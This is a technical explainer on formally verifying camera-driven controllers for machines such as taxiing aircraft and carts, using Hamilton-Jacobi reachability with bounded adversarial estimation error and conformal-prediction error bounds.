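# Verifying perception-driven controllers as one closed-loop map with adversarial disturbance and estimation error

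## The parts of a perception-driven control loop and what a reachability tool computes

A perception-driven controller steers a machine using software that estimates where the machine is from camera images or other sensor data. Drones, taxiing aircraft and planetary rovers can all work this way. Verifying such a controller means proving mathematically that the machine will stay out of certain dangerous situations for a stated length of time, under any conditions within stated limits.

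The usual tool for the proof is reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can get into. According to Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, it grew out of model checking, a technique from the early 1980s for proving properties of digital systems, and researchers extended it to continuous motion in the 1990s. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, present what they believe is the first framework that uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to verify controllers that act on uncertain estimates. This form of the analysis aims to compute the exact set of unsafe states.

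### An aircraft on a runway

A small aircraft taxis along a runway at a constant speed v of 5 metres per second, steering to stay on the centreline. A camera on its wing films the runway, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from each image, and a one-line formula converts the estimate into a steering command. The table lists the parts.

| Symbol | Part | On the runway |
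|---|---|---|
| x | State: the numbers that describe the physical system at an instant | Sideways distance from the centreline p_x (positive to the right), distance along the runway p_y, heading error θ |
| u | Control input | Turn rate |
| d | Disturbance: an outside influence on the motion itself, known only to lie in a given set | A crosswind, for example |
| f(x,u,d) | Dynamics: how fast the state changes | p_x changes at v sin θ, p_y at v cos θ, θ at u |
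| p | Observation map: from the true state to what the sensor reports | From position and heading to a camera image |
| q | State estimator: from the observation to an estimate of the state | The neural network |
| x̂ | State estimate | Estimated p̂_x and θ̂ |
| e | Estimation error, x̂ − x | For example, 4 metres too far left |
| π | Controller: from the estimate to the control input | u = tan(a·p̂_x + b·θ̂), with a = −0.013 and b = −0.44 |
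| F | Failure set: the states the system must never enter | 10 metres or more from the centreline, on either side |

Nobody can write p as a formula, since it would have to describe the paint on the runway, the light and the lens. Lin and colleagues get around this by giving the estimator a second input, the error e, so that x̂ = q(p(x), e). A hypothetical adversary chooses e from a fixed error set.

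Disturbance and estimation error affect the aircraft differently. A crosswind pushes the aircraft sideways whatever the controller does. An estimation error affects the aircraft only through π, by corrupting the next command, so a controller that didn't use p̂_x would be unaffected by errors in it.

### Why testing the vision network does not settle safety

The danger of a perception error depends on where the aircraft is when the error occurs, so measuring the network's error on many labelled images is not enough to check the aircraft. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) gives the example of a fast drone, for which the same wrong prediction matters far more near a wall than in an empty hallway.

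If the estimator in the runway model always places the aircraft 4 metres too far left, an aircraft that starts on the centreline drifts right until it is 4 metres off, where the estimate is zero. It stays there, 6 metres short of the 10-metre line. An aircraft that starts 9 metres right of the centreline, pointing outward by 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees), turns back in time if the estimate is perfect, after peaking at roughly 9.8 metres. With the 4-metre error, the controller receives 5 metres instead of 9 and commands a gentler turn, so the aircraft crosses the 10-metre line.

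Errors also tend to be larger in some places than in others, which an average over a test set does not show. When Chakraborty and Bansal analysed a taxiing network on images from a flight simulator, the failures it caused clustered near the runway's edges. An aircraft that is close to the edge and points away from the centreline sees little of the runway, so the network's errors were unusually high where the aircraft had the least room for them.

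The loop also has feedback, since each command changes the state, which changes the next image and so the next error. From one starting position, the network mistook a side marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft taxied normally when the marking was masked out of the images, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to cause the error. Simulating the whole loop from random starting states finds such cases, but slowly; finding this one took 145 simulations on average. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan report systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

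### Reachable sets, forward and backward

Reachability analysis computes sets of states rather than single runs. The forward reachable set at time t contains every state the system can occupy at t after starting anywhere in a set X₀, under any disturbance and estimation error their sets allow. To prove safety, one computes this set for every time up to the horizon T and checks that none of the sets intersects F.

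The backward version starts from the failure set and asks which states lead there. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the adversary can bring the system into F within the time horizon:

BRT = { x : for some d(·) and e(·), the trajectory from x is in F at some time τ between t₀ and T }

Here d(·) and e(·) are the full histories of the disturbance and error, which may vary over time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines a backward reachable *set* as the states that can reach the target at exactly the final time, and a backward reachable *tube* as the states that can reach it at or before the final time. An aircraft that leaves the runway after five seconds and rolls back on after eight has still failed. Its starting state is certain to be in the tube but may not be in the set.

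A forward computation determines whether one chosen set of starting states is safe. A backward computation classifies all states at once, and any starting set that lies entirely outside the resulting tube is safe.

Neither set is easy to compute exactly. Althoff and colleagues point out that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable. Most tools therefore compute a set that certainly contains the true one. The result is sound, meaning that no unsafe state is labeled safe, provided the model's assumptions hold. It is also conservative, meaning that some safe states are labeled unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would be sound too, so the main practical difference between methods is how much conservatism they add.

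A reachability tool can therefore prove that a bound holds, but failing to prove it doesn't mean the bound is violated. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show this with two versions of an insulin pump's control algorithm. For one, the computed set proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, the analysis fails to establish the bound, but the computed set may just be too large.

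In a vision-based system, a reachability tool's guarantee applies to the real machine only as far as the sensor model is faithful, as *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) notes at the outset. If the real network can err by 5 metres but the error set includes errors only up to 4 metres, a sound tool will still certify states from which the aircraft can leave the runway.

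This worst-case guarantee covers every history of errors that stays inside the error set, including histories that no real network would produce, and it requires no probabilities. A probabilistic guarantee, such as "at most one run in a thousand leaves the runway", can be much less pessimistic, but it requires a believable distribution for the errors. That distribution is hard to obtain when successive images look alike and their errors are correlated. The two kinds of guarantee are easy to confuse. Lin and colleagues certify their aircraft's starting state for error bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors measured on test images, but this percentage is a share of individual errors and does not give the probability that a whole run ends well.

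### The Hamilton-Jacobi formulation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the backward reachable tube by computing the margin by which the system avoids failure, rather than only whether it fails.

The computation starts with a failure function l(x), which is zero or less exactly when x lies in the failure set F. It is usually the signed distance to F. For the aircraft, l(x) = 10 − |p_x|, the number of metres left before the runway's edge.

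Next comes the value function, the worst-case smallest margin along the trajectory that starts from state x at time t. In the standard theory two players compete over it. The controller picks u to make the margin large and the disturbance picks d to make it small:

V(x,t) = max_u min_d min_τ l(ξ(τ)), with τ running from t to T

where ξ(τ) is the state at time τ. The innermost minimum selects the worst moment of the run. The aircraft that started 9 metres out shows how l and V differ. Its present margin l is 1 metre. If the adversary may use a 4-metre error, though, then over a horizon of a few seconds V is below zero, since at least one permitted history of errors takes the aircraft off the runway.

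The equation for V follows from one observation. The smallest margin from now on is either the margin at this instant or the smallest margin from an instant later, whichever is less. For a short time step δ,

V(x,t) ≈ min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x + δ·f(x,u,d), t + δ) }

To first order, the later value equals V(x,t) plus δ times (D_t V + ∇V·f), where D_t V is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state and ∇V is its gradient, the direction in state space in which the value rises fastest. Subtract V(x,t) from both sides, drop the positive factor δ (which cannot affect whether the smaller of two numbers is zero), and what remains is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

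min{ D_t V + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x,T) = l(x)

H = max_u min_d ∇V · f(x,u,d)

∇V · f is the rate at which the value changes because the system is moving, and the Hamiltonian H is that rate when both players choose their best inputs. D_t V is the rate at which the value at a fixed state changes with time. If the dynamics and input sets do not change over time, that value can only stay the same or rise as T approaches, because the adversary has less time left.

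Setting the outer minimum to zero means that neither expression is negative and at least one is zero. Where l − V is zero, the present margin is the smallest of the whole run. Where l − V is positive, the smallest margin is still to come. D_t V + H must then be zero, so V stays constant along the motion while both players play optimally. The final condition is V(x,T) = l(x) because no future remains at the horizon, which leaves only the present margin. A solver starts from this condition and works backward to t₀. The unsafe set is every state with V(x,t₀) ≤ 0.

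The order of max and min gives the disturbance an advantage, since it responds to the control input at the same instant. Bansal and colleagues explain that a guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including the one that is worst for whatever the controller chose, even though a real disturbance such as wind doesn't react to the controller. The same equation also applies to reaching a goal, with the roles of control and disturbance exchanged. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) presents the goal-reaching case first, so anyone who uses its Hamiltonian for a safety problem has to swap min and max.

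Identifying exactly the unsafe states with V ≤ 0 takes more care than textbooks suggest. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this generally requires two conditions besides the usual regularity of the dynamics. The failure set must include its own boundary, and, for each state and control input, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its members. In the paper's counterexample, the disturbance can push only fully left or fully right. It can bring the system arbitrarily close to a single forbidden point, so V is zero, but the controller can always avoid hitting that point exactly. The conditions matter only for states where V equals zero. States with V above zero are safe either way, and the paper tells practitioners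 not to worry. The taxiing aircraft meets both conditions, because "10 metres or more" includes the boundary and errors drawn from a box affect only the turn rate, which they can move continuously between two extremes.

The two-player game in the standard theory assumes that the controller knows the true state and can choose any input. This does not fit a camera-driven aircraft, whose controller is a fixed formula that acts on the estimate x̂. Fixing the controller removes the maximisation over inputs and leaves only a minimisation over disturbance and estimation error together.

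Solvers usually compute V on a grid of states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 101 points per variable has about a million points for the aircraft's three variables and about a trillion for six. For a six-variable rocket landing, Borquez and colleagues train a neural network to approximate V and then bound its error by sampling. This bound holds with high confidence rather than certainty, so the solver makes the result probabilistic even though the adversary is still worst-case.

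### Pushing sets forward

Set-propagation tools, the other large family, bound the reachable states without computing a value function. They start with the set of initial states, compute a simple shape that contains every state the system can reach within a short time step, and repeat from that shape until the time horizon. If the controller is a neural network, each step must also bound the commands the network can issue for any state estimate consistent with the current shape.

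The tools differ mainly in the shapes they use. A box gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by any number between −1 and 1, so its sides can slant where a box's cannot. A star set is similar, but its scaling numbers can be subject to any stated constraint. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Althoff and colleagues compare these and several other shapes by which operations each supports and how much computation those operations take.

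Simple shapes are quick to compute with, but the excess added at one step carries into the next, which is called the wrapping effect. For example, rotating a square by 45 degrees and enclosing it in an upright box doubles the area. After repeating this with each new box for eight rotations in total, the true set is back where it began, but the box has 256 times its area. Zonotopes avoid this growth because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope. Nonlinear dynamics are harder to handle because they bend sets into shapes that no simple family fits exactly, so every step must add some margin to remain sound.

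## Writing controller, sensor and estimator as one map

A reachability tool requires a single function that gives the state's rate of change from the state and the inputs an adversary may choose. The runway model is still a chain of four functions. Lin and colleagues combine them into one by substitution, and this step is the core of their framework, RoVer-CoRe. They posted the work in November 2025 and published it at the Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference in June 2026.

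### From four functions to one

At every instant the loop runs through four steps, where o is the observation and ẋ is the rate of change of the state:

o = p(x)

x̂ = q(o, e)

u = π(x̂)

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

Putting p(x) in place of o gives x̂ = q(p(x), e). Putting that into the controller gives u = π(q(p(x), e)), and putting the command into the dynamics gives the closed-loop map:

h(x, d, e) = f(x, π(q(p(x), e)), d)

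The observation, the estimate and the command are now intermediate results inside h. Only the state and the two adversarial inputs remain. For the taxiing aircraft, if the errors e_x and e_θ simply add to the true position and heading, the three components of h are

ṗ_x = v sin θ

ṗ_y = v cos θ

θ̇ = tan(a·(p_x + e_x) + b·(θ + e_θ))

This map has three state variables and two error variables, far fewer than the thousands of pixels in a camera image. The errors appear only in the last line, the turn rate.

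The property to verify, for a starting state x₀ at time t₀, is

for all e(·), for all d(·), for all τ in [t₀, T]: ξ(τ) is not in F

where ξ is the trajectory that h produces from x₀, and e(·) and d(·) stay in their sets at every instant. The states that violate this property are exactly the backward reachable tube. Every quantifier is "for all", so their order makes no difference, and a single pair of histories that leads into F is enough to refute the property.

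### Who sees the true state

It is tempting to keep the standard two-player game and add the estimation error to it as one more disturbance. This does not work, because f(x, u, d) has no place for e. The error acts only through the command u, which the control player in the game picks directly. Bansal and colleagues give that player's best choice, which for a safety problem is

u*(x, t) = the u that maximises min_d ∇V(x,t) · f(x, u, d)

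The choice depends on the true state x, and the expression contains no estimate. Adding a minimisation over e would change nothing because no term depends on e, so the computed unsafe set would be the same for a perfect camera and a broken one.

A cart on a straight rail shows how misleading that can be. Its position x, in metres from the middle of the rail, follows ẋ = u + d, where u is the commanded velocity and d is wind drift of up to 0.4 metres per second in either direction. The cart fails if it gets 0.25 metres or more from the middle, and its position estimate can be wrong by up to 0.3 metres. In the standard game, every position inside the limits is safe if the maximum commanded speed exceeds the maximum drift, because a player who sees x can always steer the cart back towards the middle.

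No controller that relies on the estimate can achieve this. While the cart is inside the limits, the adversary can choose e = −x, which makes the estimate zero. Suppose the cart runs twice from the same point, once with the wind at +0.4 and once at −0.4. Every estimate is zero in both runs, so the controller issues the same commands even if it remembers earlier estimates, and the two positions move apart at 0.8 metres per second. After 0.625 seconds they are 0.5 metres apart, the full width of the safe stretch, so the cart has failed in at least one run.

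The standard game therefore overestimates the safety of a machine that steers by camera. A fixed controller acting on estimates cannot keep the machine safe from a state that the game labels unsafe, and it may also fail from a state that the game labels safe. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) describes the same problem for a safety filter, a component that overrides the ordinary controller at the edge of the unsafe set. If the filter acts on an estimate, the true state may already be inside the unsafe set when the filter intervenes. A fixed safety margin is a poor remedy because the error keeps changing as the estimator reacts to new measurements. A margin that covers the error now may not cover it later, and one large enough for the worst moment is needlessly cautious wherever the estimate is accurate.

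Lin and colleagues point out that taking perfect state information away from the control player changes the structure of the game, and they leave that problem to future work. They verify a controller that somebody has already designed, so π(q(p(x), e)) determines u at every instant. Without the maximisation over u, the value function and the Hamiltonian become:

V(x,t) = min over d(·), e(·) and τ of l(ξ(τ))

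H = min over d and e of ∇V · h(x, d, e)

The variational inequality has the same form as before, with this H in place of the old one. It now includes the error, and existing solvers can handle the problem because it has the same form as for any other system with a disturbance.

The one-sided problem is also simpler because it doesn't have to specify what each player knows about the other's moves, as a two-player game does. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the usual rule for such games: if two control histories agree up to some moment, the disturbance's responses to them must also agree up to that moment. Otherwise the disturbance could react to commands that the controller has not issued yet. With a fixed controller this rule is unnecessary. The adversary can plan its whole history in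 advance and would gain nothing by waiting, because no opponent can make an unexpected move.

The minimisation inside H remains hard. If π is a neural network, ∇V · h can have many local minima as e varies, and a solver that returns a non-global minimum will overestimate H and may label unsafe states safe. Lin and colleagues solve the minimisation exactly for simple controllers and compute a lower bound for complicated ones.

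### Adding the error to the true state

The general map still contains p, which has no formula. Lin and colleagues remove both p and q by assuming that the estimate is the true state plus a bounded error:

x̂ = x + e, so that h(x, d, e) = f(x, π(x + e), d)

The error e is the estimator's output minus the true state, so this equation holds for any camera and network. The assumption is that e stays inside the error set.

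If the error set contains every error that occurs in use, the simplification loses no generality. The history of x̂ − x in any real run is one that the adversary was allowed to choose, so the verification already covers that run. Errors that occur only inside F do not matter, since the run has failed by then. How large to make the error bound ē is a separate question.

Replacing q(p(x), e) with x + e makes the analysis conservative because it ignores how the error depends on the state. In the real system, the state determines what the camera sees, and the image largely determines the error. If the network makes 4-metre errors only near the runway's edge, a single error set must still allow 4 metres everywhere, so the adversary can use such an error on the centreline. The replacement also ignores the link between successive errors. A real network tends to make similar errors on similar images,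 but the adversary can switch from one extreme to the other between instants.

Letting the error set depend on the state keeps part of the link. The Hamilton-Jacobi formulation allows this because the minimisation in H is done separately at each state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a related device called a perception contract. Their loop has the same nested form, except that the uncertain input is the environment, such as rain or fog, and it stays fixed throughout a run. A perception contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of outputs that the perception system may produce there. The real output must always lie in M(x), and every output in M(x) must lead the controller to keep the system inside a chosen safe region. The additive model corresponds to a contract in which M(x) is a fixed set shifted by x.

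A contract, like an error set, fails when real outputs fall outside what it allows. Miao and colleagues used contracts learned from data to correct a simulated car's perception while it drove. The correction prevented 33 of 45 safety violations, and they attribute the remaining 12 to outputs outside the learned contract.

### The cart, solved by hand

The cart is simple enough to verify without a computer. Let its controller steer toward the middle in proportion to the estimated distance, u = −k·x̂, where the positive number k is the gain. Substituting x̂ = x + e gives the closed-loop map:

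ẋ = −k(x + e) + d = −kx − ke + d

Suppose the error is at most ē in size and the drift at most d̄. When the cart is to the right of the middle, the adversary pushes it outward hardest with e = −ē and d = d̄, so

ẋ ≤ −kx + kē + d̄

The right-hand side is negative whenever x is greater than ē + d̄/k. Beyond that distance the cart moves back toward the middle whatever the adversary does, and the same holds on the left by symmetry. The distance from the middle therefore settles within

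ē + d̄/k

in the sense that any excess shrinks at least as fast as e^(−kt), where this e is the base of natural logarithms. With k = 2, ē = 0.3 and d̄ = 0.4, the bound is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 metres.

The adversary can push x arbitrarily close to the bound. If it holds e at −0.3 and d at 0.4, the equation becomes ẋ = 1 − 2x, and x approaches 0.5. At x = 0.5 the estimate is 0.2, so the controller commands −0.4 metres per second, which cancels the wind. The controller is working as designed, but the position estimate it uses is off by 0.3 metres.

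The two parts of the bound respond differently to the gain:

| Gain k | From estimation error (m) | From wind (m) | Bound (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

A higher gain suppresses the disturbance but not the sensing error. Raising k drives the *estimated* distance toward zero, but the true distance can differ from it by up to ē. No controller can guarantee a limit below 0.3 metres, because the argument with two runs and opposite winds rules out any such limit. Keeping this cart reliably closer to the middle requires better sensing.

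The example can also serve as a check on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The failure limit is 0.25 metres, so l(x) = 0.25 − |x|. Write s = T − t for the time remaining. For a cart between 0 and 0.5 metres to the right of the middle, with k = 2, following the worst-case motion to the horizon gives

V(x,t) = (0.5 − x)·e^(−2s) − 0.25

At s = 0, V equals l(x), as required. The time derivative is D_t V = (1 − 2x)·e^(−2s), and the gradient is −e^(−2s). Because the gradient is negative, the inputs that attain the minimum in H are those that make ẋ largest, again e = −0.3 and d = 0.4, which gives H = −(1 − 2x)·e^(−2s). D_t V + H is therefore zero, and V never exceeds l, so V satisfies the variational inequality.

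With 0.2 seconds remaining, V is zero or less for every position at least 0.127 metres from the middle. With 0.35 seconds remaining, V is negative everywhere, and the adversary can defeat this controller even from the middle. With perfect sensing, the same cart with the same gain would settle within 0.2 metres and never reach the limit from inside it.

The cart example also shows how conservative a uniform error set can be. Suppose the error can reach 0.3 metres when the cart is more than 0.6 metres from the middle, but is at most 0.1 metres when it is closer. The cart then returns from any distance and settles within 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 metres of the middle. A verification that allows 0.3 metres of error everywhere gives a bound of 0.5 metres.

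### The same map in discrete time and with a sensor input

Many tools work in discrete time, where the model gives the next state instead of a rate of change. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe the perception network's output at step i as

y_i = g(x_i) + v_i

where g(x_i) is the part of the state that the controller needs, such as a car's lateral position in its lane, and v_i is the network's error. Substituting this into a known, fixed controller gives the closed loop:

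x_{i+1} = f(x_i, π(g(x_i) + v_i))

The error v has the same role as e. As with x + e, the equation holds for any network because v is defined as the network's error, and the only assumption is the bound on v. Using g instead of the full state avoids having to bound errors in quantities that the controller never uses. Geng and colleagues apply the model to a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images and to a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses walls with lidar (laser ranging). They let the error bound vary between regions of the state space because images may blur at high speed and laser beams may reflect badly at certain angles.

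The discrete-time structure is older. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) models linear dynamics in closed loop with a fixed neural-network controller. It includes one bounded noise on the measurement, which corresponds to e, and another on the motion, which corresponds to d.

Another version puts the uncertainty in front of the perception network instead of behind it. Akinwande and colleagues give the sensor an input ξ, which stands for conditions such as lighting and weather. In the notation used here, one step of their closed loop is

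x_{i+1} = x_i + δ·( f₀(x_i) + B·π(p(x_i, ξ_i)) + d_i )

where δ is the length of the step, f₀ is the motion without control, and the matrix B converts the command into motion. The network π goes straight from image to command, so there is no separate estimate. The adversary chooses ξ and d.

This map keeps the link between state and estimation error that x + e drops. The adversary can choose bad light but not the network's response to the resulting image, so it can produce an error only at states where some allowed condition causes that error. If the sensor returns the true state, p(x, ξ) = x, the map becomes an ordinary closed loop with full state information. Akinwande and colleagues use this fact to apply methods for state-based systems to vision-based ones. The approach requires a model of p, which in practice is a generative model of the camera.

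Akinwande and colleagues train their camera model on runs in which the conditions stay fixed throughout, but the system they verify lets the conditions change independently at every step, so it does not keep the link between successive images. The guarantee therefore covers a scene that flickers between bright and dark from one frame to the next, as well as every more realistic scene.

### What the simple map requires

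The substitution is valid only under four conditions:

1. The controller is fixed.
2. The estimator has no memory.
3. The dynamics are known, apart from a bounded disturbance.
4. The update schedule is known.

A fixed controller can be arbitrarily complicated, but h must include all of it. Changing a gain or adding an emergency backup controller produces a different h. If the controller is still to be chosen, the game again includes a control player, and the analysis must specify what that player can observe. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, address this by moving the game from the true state to the estimate, while Paudel and Borquez play it over the estimate together with its uncertainty.

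The condition on memory comes from the form q(p(x), e), in which the estimate depends only on the current observation. Many real estimators combine each new image with their previous estimate. The state x then no longer determines what the estimator will do next, because two runs can reach the same x with different histories. The additive form x + e remains sound for such an estimator if the error set covers its errors throughout every run. Errors measured on separate images cannot establish this because they do not capture how errors build up during a run.

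Known dynamics means that f is correct up to the disturbance. Suppose the cart's motor delivers only 80% of the commanded velocity. The effective gain then falls from 2 to 1.6, and the cart can settle as far as 0.3 + 0.4/1.6 = 0.55 metres from the middle, outside the guaranteed 0.5 metres. A verifier who suspects a weak motor has to enlarge the disturbance set to cover the missing 20% of each command.

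The update schedule matters because the continuous map assumes that the controller responds at every instant, whereas a real controller holds each command until it computes the next. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, show that holding a command can be treated as an error in the state. A controller that acts at time t on a state measured at time t_i applies k(x + e), where k is their controller and e = x(t_i) − x(t) is the difference between the measured state and the present one. On the runway, an aircraft that points 0.25 radians away from the centreline moves sideways by about 1.2 metres in a second. If the controller uses an estimate that is one second old, the error set has to allow for those 1.2 metres in addition to the network's own error. Bounding this extra error requires a known limit on the time between updates.

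For the cart, the effect of the schedule can be worked out exactly. If the controller updates every δ seconds, then

x_{i+1} = (1 − kδ)·x_i − kδ·e_i + δ·d_i

where d_i is the average drift during the step. As long as kδ is at most 1, the old bound of 0.5 metres still holds for k = 2. With an update every 0.75 seconds, the factor 1 − kδ is −0.5, so each command overshoots the middle, and the bound rises to 1.5 metres. With updates a second or more apart, there is no bound at all, since an adversary that alternates its inputs can drive the cart ever farther out.

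Bahati and colleagues also warn that discrete-time designs usually guarantee safety only at the sampling instants, so a system can leave the safe set and return between samples. The cart cannot do this, because under a constant command its greatest possible distance from the middle always occurs at the start or end of the step. For a more complex system, a verifier using a discrete-time map has to check the time between samples separately.

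Faster updates are not always safer. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, studies the closely related loop ẋ = f(x, k(x + e) + d), where e is the measurement error and d is the error in the command. He finds that when the controller is discontinuous, small measurement errors are a more serious problem than small errors in the command. For example, suppose a system moves around a circle toward a target at the bottom, going clockwise if it is to the right of the top and counterclockwise if it is to the left. If the system is just left of the top but its measurement places it on the right, it moves back toward the top. With fast updates, repeated errors like this can keep it near the top indefinitely. If it keeps each chosen direction for some minimum time, it gets far enough from the top that the next measurement puts it on the correct side, even when the first direction was wrong.

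## Deciding how large an estimation error to allow

Whoever verifies the controller has to choose the set of errors e allowed in the model x̂ = x + e. The set needs to include the errors that the real network makes, but if it is too large, the tool certifies few states or none.

### A box around the errors on test images

The simplest method needs only a set of images with known true states. An engineer runs the network on each image, subtracts the true state from the estimate, and picks limits that contain a chosen share of the errors. Lin and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft, with one limit for the position error and one for the heading error, so the error set is a box. Raising the share enlarges the box, and the engineer can repeat the verification with larger boxes until it fails. For the aircraft's starting state, verification succeeds up to a share of 0.9968.

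The corners of such a box pair the largest position error with the largest heading error, which may never occur together in one image, so the box is conservative. It can also cover fewer images than either limit does alone. If each limit covers 99.68% of the errors of its own kind, up to 0.64% of the images can fall outside at least one limit, and the box may cover only 99.36%. The errors left out are the largest ones, and the verification does not account for them, however large they are.

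The bigger problem is that coverage per image is not coverage per run. Suppose a 20-second run uses ten images a second, 200 in all, and each error has a 99.68% chance of lying inside the box, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 do is

0.9968²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53

so nearly half of all runs would contain at least one error that the certificate does not cover. To keep 95% of runs inside the box, it would have to cover about 99.974% of images.

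Real errors are correlated, so the 53% is only an illustration. If the large errors clustered completely, so that a run had either 200 errors outside the box or none, 99.68% of runs would stay inside. If they were spread out with at most one per run, 64% of runs would contain one and 36% would stay inside. The per-image figure of 99.68% is compatible with anything between these extremes. The certificate no longer applies to a run once an error falls outside the box, though the run may not end in a crash.

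### One score per run

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a finite sample of scores into a bound on the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use for autonomous systems. A score can be any number that measures how badly a prediction went. To get a guarantee per run, take the largest estimation error during the run as its score. Record N calibration runs, sort their scores from smallest to largest, and use as the bound the score in position

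⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable failure probability and the brackets mean rounding up. The next run's score is at or below this bound with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof is based on ranking the new run's score among the N calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1. With 19 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the formula gives position 19, which is the largest calibration score. The new score exceeds it only if it is the largest of all 20, which has a 1 in 20 chance of happening. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or how the network works.

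It does assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the scores, including the new one, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Images within a run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it. Whole runs are exchangeable if each has an independently drawn starting state and conditions, even when the errors within a run are strongly correlated.

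If the position in the formula is greater than N, there is no finite bound. The method therefore needs

N ≥ 1/α − 1

calibration runs. The number rises quickly when several bounds have to hold together. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so an engineer who wants an overall α can give each of M bounds a share α/M.

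| Bounds that must all hold | Share of α = 0.05 for each | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole run | 0.05 | 19 |
| One for each of 10 regions of the state space | 0.005 | 199 |
| One for each of 200 time steps | 0.00025 | 3,999 |

These are bare minimums. With exactly 19 runs the bound is the worst score seen, so a single odd run determines it.

The probability 1 − α is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so the coverage from one small set can be substantially lower. With 19 runs, there is about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all of them come from the best 90% of possible runs, in which case the bound covers less than 90% of future runs. Lindemann and colleagues note that the true coverage follows a beta distribution that narrows as N grows. For 1,500 runs and α = 0.05, its standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points, which is small enough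 to ignore in most cases.

An engineer can instead ask for 99% confidence that the calibration set gives a bound with at least 95% coverage. The largest score from 90 runs is enough, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. A simpler formula in the survey, which raises the quantile by a fixed correction, requires more than 900 runs for the same guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to a growing calibration set, so that it holds with high probability at every point as runs are added. That would suit a team that adds test runs every week and recomputes its bound each time.

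### Bounds that change from place to place

A single error bound for the whole run has to be as large as the errors in the worst place the machine visits. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) deals with robots that use cameras to follow a leader. Their estimation errors are small near the centre of the image and much larger near the edge of the field of view, so the paper sorts the calibration data into categories and computes a bound for each.

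Ideally every state would have its own bound, but Lindemann and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. A workable substitute is to divide the state space into a finite number of regions, each with its own bound. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, February 2025) combined such regions with reachability analysis, and Geng and colleagues developed the method further that December.

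Each region S_i, for i = 1, …, M, has its own error bound η_i. For each calibration run that enters S_i, the score is the network's largest error while the state is in that region, including any return visits. Applying the quantile rule to these scores with failure probability α_i gives η_i. If the α_i sum to α, then by the union bound, the error stays within the current region's bound throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee covers whole runs because the scores use the largest error per run rather than every error separately.

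A reachability tool then treats each η_i as a hard limit and computes worst-case sets X₁ to X_T, one for each time step. Geng and colleagues prove that the true state stays inside these sets for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. The sets contain every state reachable while the errors respect their limits, so the true state can leave them only if some earlier error exceeded its limit, which happens in at most a fraction α of runs. The adversary is still worst-case within the limits, and probability applies only to whether a run respects them.

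Because the errors come from complete runs, they include any error that an estimator with memory accumulates along the way. This is useful for Geng and colleagues' racing car, whose network feeds a particle filter. The filter tracks many guesses about the car's position and reweights them with each measurement.

### Choosing the regions and keeping the computation finite

Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to choose the regions, which matter as much as the bounds. Each candidate specifies where to cut the state space into boxes along the state variables and how to divide α among the boxes. A candidate scores well if its bounds are small where the calibration data are dense and small early in the run, because errors allowed early have the most time to inflate the reachable sets. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random candidates, keeps the better half, replaces the rest by combining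 and randomly changing the ones it kept, and repeats this 100 times.

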